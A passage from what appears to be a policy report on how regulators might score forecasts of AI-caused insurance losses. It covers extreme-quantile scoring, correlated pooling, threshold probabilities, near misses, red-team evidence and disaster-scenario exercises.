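In the running example, VaR at level 0.80 is $7.9 million and ES is $23.8 million. Twenty quarters contain four exceedances on average, and the chance of none is 1%. If forecaster A again reports half the true values, A has a better average log score than the truthful forecaster B in roughly 30% of twenty-quarter records, compared with about half at level 0.95. Bauer also found in simulations that Diebold-Mariano tests generally behave better at less extreme levels.

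The drawback is that someone still has to extrapolate to the severe losses. The table shows three forecasters who agree that VaR at level 0.80 is $7.9 million but assume different tail indices.

| Tail index | ES at 0.80 | VaR at 0.95 | ES at 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $12 million | $13 million | $41 million |
| 1.5 | $24 million | $20 million | $278 million |
| 1.1 | $87 million | $28 million | $2.5 billion |

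Scoring ES at level 0.80 provides some evidence about the index, but most of that evidence comes from the same rare losses as before. With an index of 1.5, the worst 5% of quarters account for 63% of ES at level 0.80. An estimate of the index from four exceedances has a standard error of about half its value. The extrapolation also assumes that severe losses are larger versions of moderate ones, and a fault that hits every agent at once would violate that assumption.

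Gandy, Jana and Veraart (2020), in *Scoring Predictions at Extreme Quantiles*, test how well forecasters extrapolate into the tail from limited data. They shorten the data and lower the level together to keep the forecasting problem equally hard. With twenty quarters and a target level of 0.95, one version of their method would have each forecaster fit a model to only five quarters and predict VaR at level 0.80. Five quarters contain one expected exceedance at that level, as twenty do at 0.95. The tester scores the prediction on the other fifteen quarters, which contain three expected exceedances, and repeats the process using each block of five quarters in turn for fitting.

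In the paper's simulations, this method picked good forecasts more efficiently than ordinary scoring, as long as the standard extreme-value curve fitted reasonably well in different parts of the data. But the simulations used 7,500 observations rather than twenty. The method also requires a model that can be refitted to old data, so testers can't use it to grade an expert's judgment. It also assumes that the data don't change much from one block to the next.

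### Pooling firms

An insurer with 100 clients observes 100 losses every quarter. If they were independent, five years would provide 2,000 observations. If each pair of clients has a correlation of ρ, however, the average over n clients is only as precise as an average over

n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

independent ones. For 100 clients and a correlation of 0.1, this is 100 / 10.9, or about 9. With 1,000 clients it is 9.9, and it can never exceed 10, however many clients the insurer adds.

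The formula needs a finite variance, which losses with a tail index of 1.5 don't have. A tester can still apply it to exceedances, because a yes-or-no outcome always has a finite variance. If a tester treats the 100 clients as independent when the correlation is 0.1, the standard error is 3.3 times too small, and a one-sided test at the 5% level wrongly declares a winner about 31% of the time. A safer method is to average the clients' score differences within each quarter and test the quarterly averages. Log score differences don't depend on scale, so a client can't dominate the average just because it is large.

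A single correlation also misses the most important kind of dependence, which is firms' shared reliance on the three providers behind more than 80% of deployments. Suppose 99 firms are split equally among three providers and their ordinary mistakes are independent. Each provider also has a 0.5% chance every quarter of a fault that costs each of its clients more than $200 million. The chance of no such fault in twenty quarters is 74%. With no such fault in the record, the tester would estimate a correlation near zero and think the record contained 1,980 independent observations, although for losses from provider faults the 99 firms provide only three independent observations a quarter.

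*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang et al., 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and identifies dependence on a few foundation models as the only new obstacle to insurability. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) suggests other shared shocks, such as an attack on AI agents that spreads from one tool to another. Actuaries have models for losses linked in this way, but Gomes notes that there are no historical AI losses to fit them to. The remaining option is to borrow numbers from cloud outages and similar events.

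Pooling is therefore a good way to grade an insurer's forecasts of mistakes clients make separately, but it adds little evidence about shared failures.

### Probabilities of passing fixed thresholds

A regulator could instead ask for the probability p that losses exceed a fixed amount, such as $50 million in a quarter. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly consistent for this probability. The Brier score is the squared error, (1−p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −log p if the event happens and −log(1−p) if it doesn't. Neither requires a finite mean loss, so both work when the tail index is below 1.

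The logarithmic score is better than the Brier score for rare events. Suppose a disaster happens after one forecaster gave it a chance of 1 in 1,000 and another gave it 1 in a million. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.998 and 0.999998, but their logarithmic scores are 6.9 and 13.8.

The difference between two forecasters' total logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the record is under one forecast than under the other. The tester can therefore read the strength of the evidence from the scores, without estimating a standard error from a handful of severe losses. After ten event-free years, the likelihood ratio in favour of an annual forecast of 1 in 1,000 over one of 1 in 100 is (0.999 / 0.99)^10, or only 1.09. It would take about 330 event-free years to reach 20. If a single event occurred in the tenth year, the ratio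 would instead be about 9 in favour of 1 in 100.

The same calculation for A and B shows how quickly the evidence runs out at higher thresholds.

| Quarterly loss above | B's probability | Expected events in 20 quarters | Likelihood ratio for A after 20 quarters without an event |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 14.1% | 2.8 | 7.6 |
| $50 million | 1.3% | 0.25 | 1.18 |
| $200 million | 0.16% | 0.03 | 1.02 |
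| $1 billion | 0.014% | 0.003 | 1.002 |

A quiet record still favours the lower forecast, but the tester can see that the advantage is negligible at the thresholds that matter most.

Asking about several thresholds also separates how often severe losses happen from how large they are. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) argue that a tester has to check both. They describe a forecast that misstates the chance of passing any high threshold by a constant factor but is right about the size of losses beyond it. A's forecast has this flaw, because it gives every threshold in the table about a third of its true probability.

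Weather forecasters already combine these tools. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) uses Brier scores at a range of temperature thresholds, a score for the intensity of the heat, and Diebold-Mariano tests to compare the AI models with a conventional weather model. But weather models produce forecasts for many places every day, while a regulator of AI losses gets one outcome per firm each quarter.

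### Why scoring only the disasters fails

Scoring forecasters only on the quarters with severe losses rewards whoever always predicts a disaster, even though those losses matter most to a regulator. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) demonstrate this with simulated data in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. One forecaster knows the true mean of each outcome, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 to that mean every time. Over 10,000 outcomes, the well-informed forecaster has a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. On the largest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist has the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12.

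The scoring function stops being consistent because selecting outcomes changes the distribution that a forecaster should describe. If a regulator in the running example scored only quarters with losses above $20 million, a forecaster would do best to report the VaR and ES of those quarters alone. These are $147 million and $442 million, more than seven times the true values.

Lerch and colleagues found the same effect in forecasts of American economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. A flexible model forecast growth best over all quarters, but a simple one looked better in the worst tenth. In the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models appeared to forecast inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which makes little sense. They also mention the seismologists who were convicted, and later acquitted, after failing to warn of the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila.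 A court that considers only the earthquake can't tell how many false alarms a forecaster who warned more readily would have raised.

The remedy is to score every quarter and put the emphasis inside the score. If a forecaster supplies a whole distribution F, where F(z) is the probability of a loss no larger than z, the tester can use

S(F, x) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{x ≤ z})² dz,

where the weight w(z) is 1 above a chosen threshold and 0 below it. This is the Brier score added up over every threshold in the tail. With such a score, Lerch and colleagues found that the well-informed forecaster beat the extremist again, by 0.018 to 0.575. For forecasts that consist of a single number, *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) offers scores that emphasize extremes in a similar way.

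Weighting doesn't add information, though. If no loss reaches the threshold, the weighted score depends only on the probabilities that the forecasters gave to the tail, and the forecast with the lightest tail scores best. In simulations with 100 observations from a heavy-tailed distribution, Lerch and colleagues found that tests with weighted scores favoured the better forecast less often as the threshold rose. Two of the three weighted scores increasingly favoured the forecast whose tail was too light. Ordinary logarithmic scores for the whole distribution were often at least as good at identifying the better forecast.

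Another approach is to score only the shape of the tail. Brehmer and Strokorb proved that no score can reliably separate forecasts with different tail indices, and Allen and colleagues showed that using several scores together doesn't help. *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (Bladt and Øhlenschlæger, 2026) avoids this problem by dividing the k largest losses by the next largest, which serves as the threshold, and scoring each forecaster's Pareto tail on the resulting ratios. The threshold rises as the record grows, so the scores eventually depend on the tail index alone.

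This method needs many large losses. The earlier record had losses of $12 million, $15 million and $40 million and seventeen quiet quarters. Dividing the two larger losses by the smallest gives ratios of 1.25 and 3.33, which are only 1.05 times as likely under an index of 1.5 as under one of 1.1. The theory also assumes that losses are independent and come from an unchanging distribution. Even a large pool can mix groups with different tails. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger tried two ways of splitting a set of American car-injury claims by a characteristic of the policyholders, and one of them changed the ranking of the five models.

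### Near misses, red-team tests and simulated losses

A near miss is a failure that another control catches in time, such as a mistaken $5 million refund that an employee stops before the money leaves. Near misses can be far more common than severe losses, and forecasters can predict how many will occur each quarter. Red-team tests, in which specialists try to make an AI system fail, provide evidence even before anyone uses the system. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares performance tests with the staged break-ins that cyber insurers use to judge a client's security. The length of tasks that agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so old insurance claims quickly become a poor guide, but specialists can test a new model immediately.

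Nobody has established how near misses or test failures translate into severe losses. Suppose a retailer records 200 near misses in five years and none becomes a severe loss. At the usual 95% confidence level, this record is compatible with any chance up to 1.5% that a near miss turns severe. Two forecasters could both predict the number of near misses perfectly, but if one put that chance at 1% and the other at 0.01%, their forecasts of the number of severe losses would differ by a factor of 100.

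The chance that an error becomes a loss may also change during a severe event. If employees stop 99% of bad refunds on an ordinary day, they may stop far fewer when every agent fails at once. In a red-team test, the number of failures depends on how hard the testers try, and an agent may behave differently than it does with real customers.

An insurer with 100 clients can check part of the link between test results and losses by seeing whether agents that fail more often in tests also cause more ordinary claims. If they don't, the test scores are a poor basis for pricing. If they do, the scores are useful for ordinary losses, but using them for disasters is still an extrapolation.

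Simulated losses have a similar limit. A simulator can produce a million quarters of losses overnight, enough for a Diebold-Mariano test, but the winning forecaster has only shown that their forecasts agree most closely with the simulator. If the forecaster and the simulator both leave out the same kind of failure, the omission won't hurt the forecaster's score.

### Asking insurers about imagined disasters

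A regulator can at least ask several people the same precise question about a disaster that has never happened. The US Treasury has done this for terrorism since 2016, under the federal programme that shares extreme terrorism losses with insurers. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb in Atlanta containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, and it specified the street corner and the wind speed. In the 2026 scenario, a hijacked cargo plane destroys data centres in Virginia and a cyberattack hits a large cloud provider.

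Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. They report that all but the smallest relevant insurers have had to take part in the terrorism exercise since 2017, that at least 90% respond, and that the programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year. They acknowledge that an AI catastrophe could be much larger than most terrorist attacks and could set off other catastrophes. An AI exercise at a similar price would probably be worth trying even if the estimates were rough, because insurers would have to find out which of their policies would pay out.

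A tester can't score the answers, because they give the size of the loss if the event happens but not the event's probability. The Treasury receives the results aggregated and anonymized, so it couldn't grade individual insurers anyway. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding probabilities. One group would write detailed scenarios, a separate group of underwriters would estimate each scenario's likelihood and cost, and the two would repeat the process. The method still leaves out disasters that nobody has imagined, so a total across the scenarios will tend to be too low.

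The exercise can measure how much insurers disagree. If two insurers estimate the same loss at $2 billion and $40 billion, at least one is wrong by a factor of about 4.5 or more, whatever the true loss is. As with hurricane models, the estimates have to cover the same hypothetical clients, and agreement is much weaker evidence than disagreement, because insurers may use the same vendor's model. The regulator could test the experts on questions that will soon have answers, such as the number of claims next quarter, but experts who do well on those may still be bad at imagining catastrophes.

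### A plan for one developer and one insurer

Suppose a developer sells a model that runs refund agents, and an insurer covers 100 retailers that use such agents. The regulator wants to grade both companies' forecasts over the twenty quarters from January 2027 to December 2031. It publishes a benchmark in advance, uses an independent adjuster as in the specimen forecast, and collects each forecast before the period it covers begins.

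| Forecast | Check | Claims it can grade in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer: VaR and ES at level 0.80 for each client and quarter | Log score against the benchmark, averaged over clients within each quarter | Whether the insurer forecasts moderately bad quarters better than the benchmark |
| Insurer: VaR and ES at level 0.95 for each client and quarter | Bets against the forecasts, using e-values | Whether the forecasts are far too low, but not whether they are right |
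| Developer: failure rate of each new model in an outside red-team test | Logarithmic score for the number of failures | Whether the developer can predict how its models behave in tests |
| Insurer: number of near misses each quarter | Logarithmic score for the count | Whether the insurer knows how often agents fail, but not how often a failure becomes severe |
| Both: annual chance that one fault in the model costs all its users more than $50 million, $200 million or $1 billion | Logarithmic score | Almost nothing at the higher thresholds, unless such a loss happens |
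| Both: cost of three imagined disasters for the same hypothetical clients | No score; the regulator publishes the estimates | How far apart the estimates are |

The forecasts at level 0.80 are the most promising. If exceedances have a correlation of 0.1 between clients, the insurer's 2,000 client-quarters carry about as much information as 183 independent ones, with 37 expected exceedances. That is more than the 25 implied by Nolde and Ziegel's minimum for fairly stable rankings, although AI losses probably have heavier tails. With a correlation of 0.3, the expected exceedances fall to 13, and the ranking would be doubtful. The regulator should publish its estimate of the correlation with the result, and decide beforehand how few exceedances would make the comparison inconclusive.

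Pooling also makes the bets at level 0.95 more powerful. The tester can average the payouts over all clients each quarter, and the average stays fair if the forecasts are correct, even when the clients' losses are closely related. If the insurer reports half the true VaR and ES for every client, each dollar bet returns $2.83 on average, instead of the $1 it would return if the forecasts were correct. With pooling, the insurer could fail the test much sooner than with a single client, as long as the clients don't all have their bad quarters together.

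The regulator has to keep the verdicts separate. If an insurer beats the benchmark at level 0.80, that is grounds for some trust in how it prices ordinary mistakes, and the regulator could let it use its own model for that. The result doesn't justify a lower capital requirement for disasters, which should continue to depend on a review of the model and on the published scenarios. If the bets reach the rejection threshold, the regulator can replace the insurer's figures with the benchmark's without waiting for the five years to end.

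A developer's good record in predicting red-team results shouldn't count as support for its estimate of catastrophic losses. Suppose the developer puts the annual chance of a fault costing more than $1 billion at 1 in 10,000, and an insurer puts it at 1 in 100. After five years without such a loss, the likelihood ratio is 1.05 in the developer's favour. If the first such loss happens in the fifth year, the ratio is about 96 in the insurer's favour, and the dated forecasts show what each had predicted.
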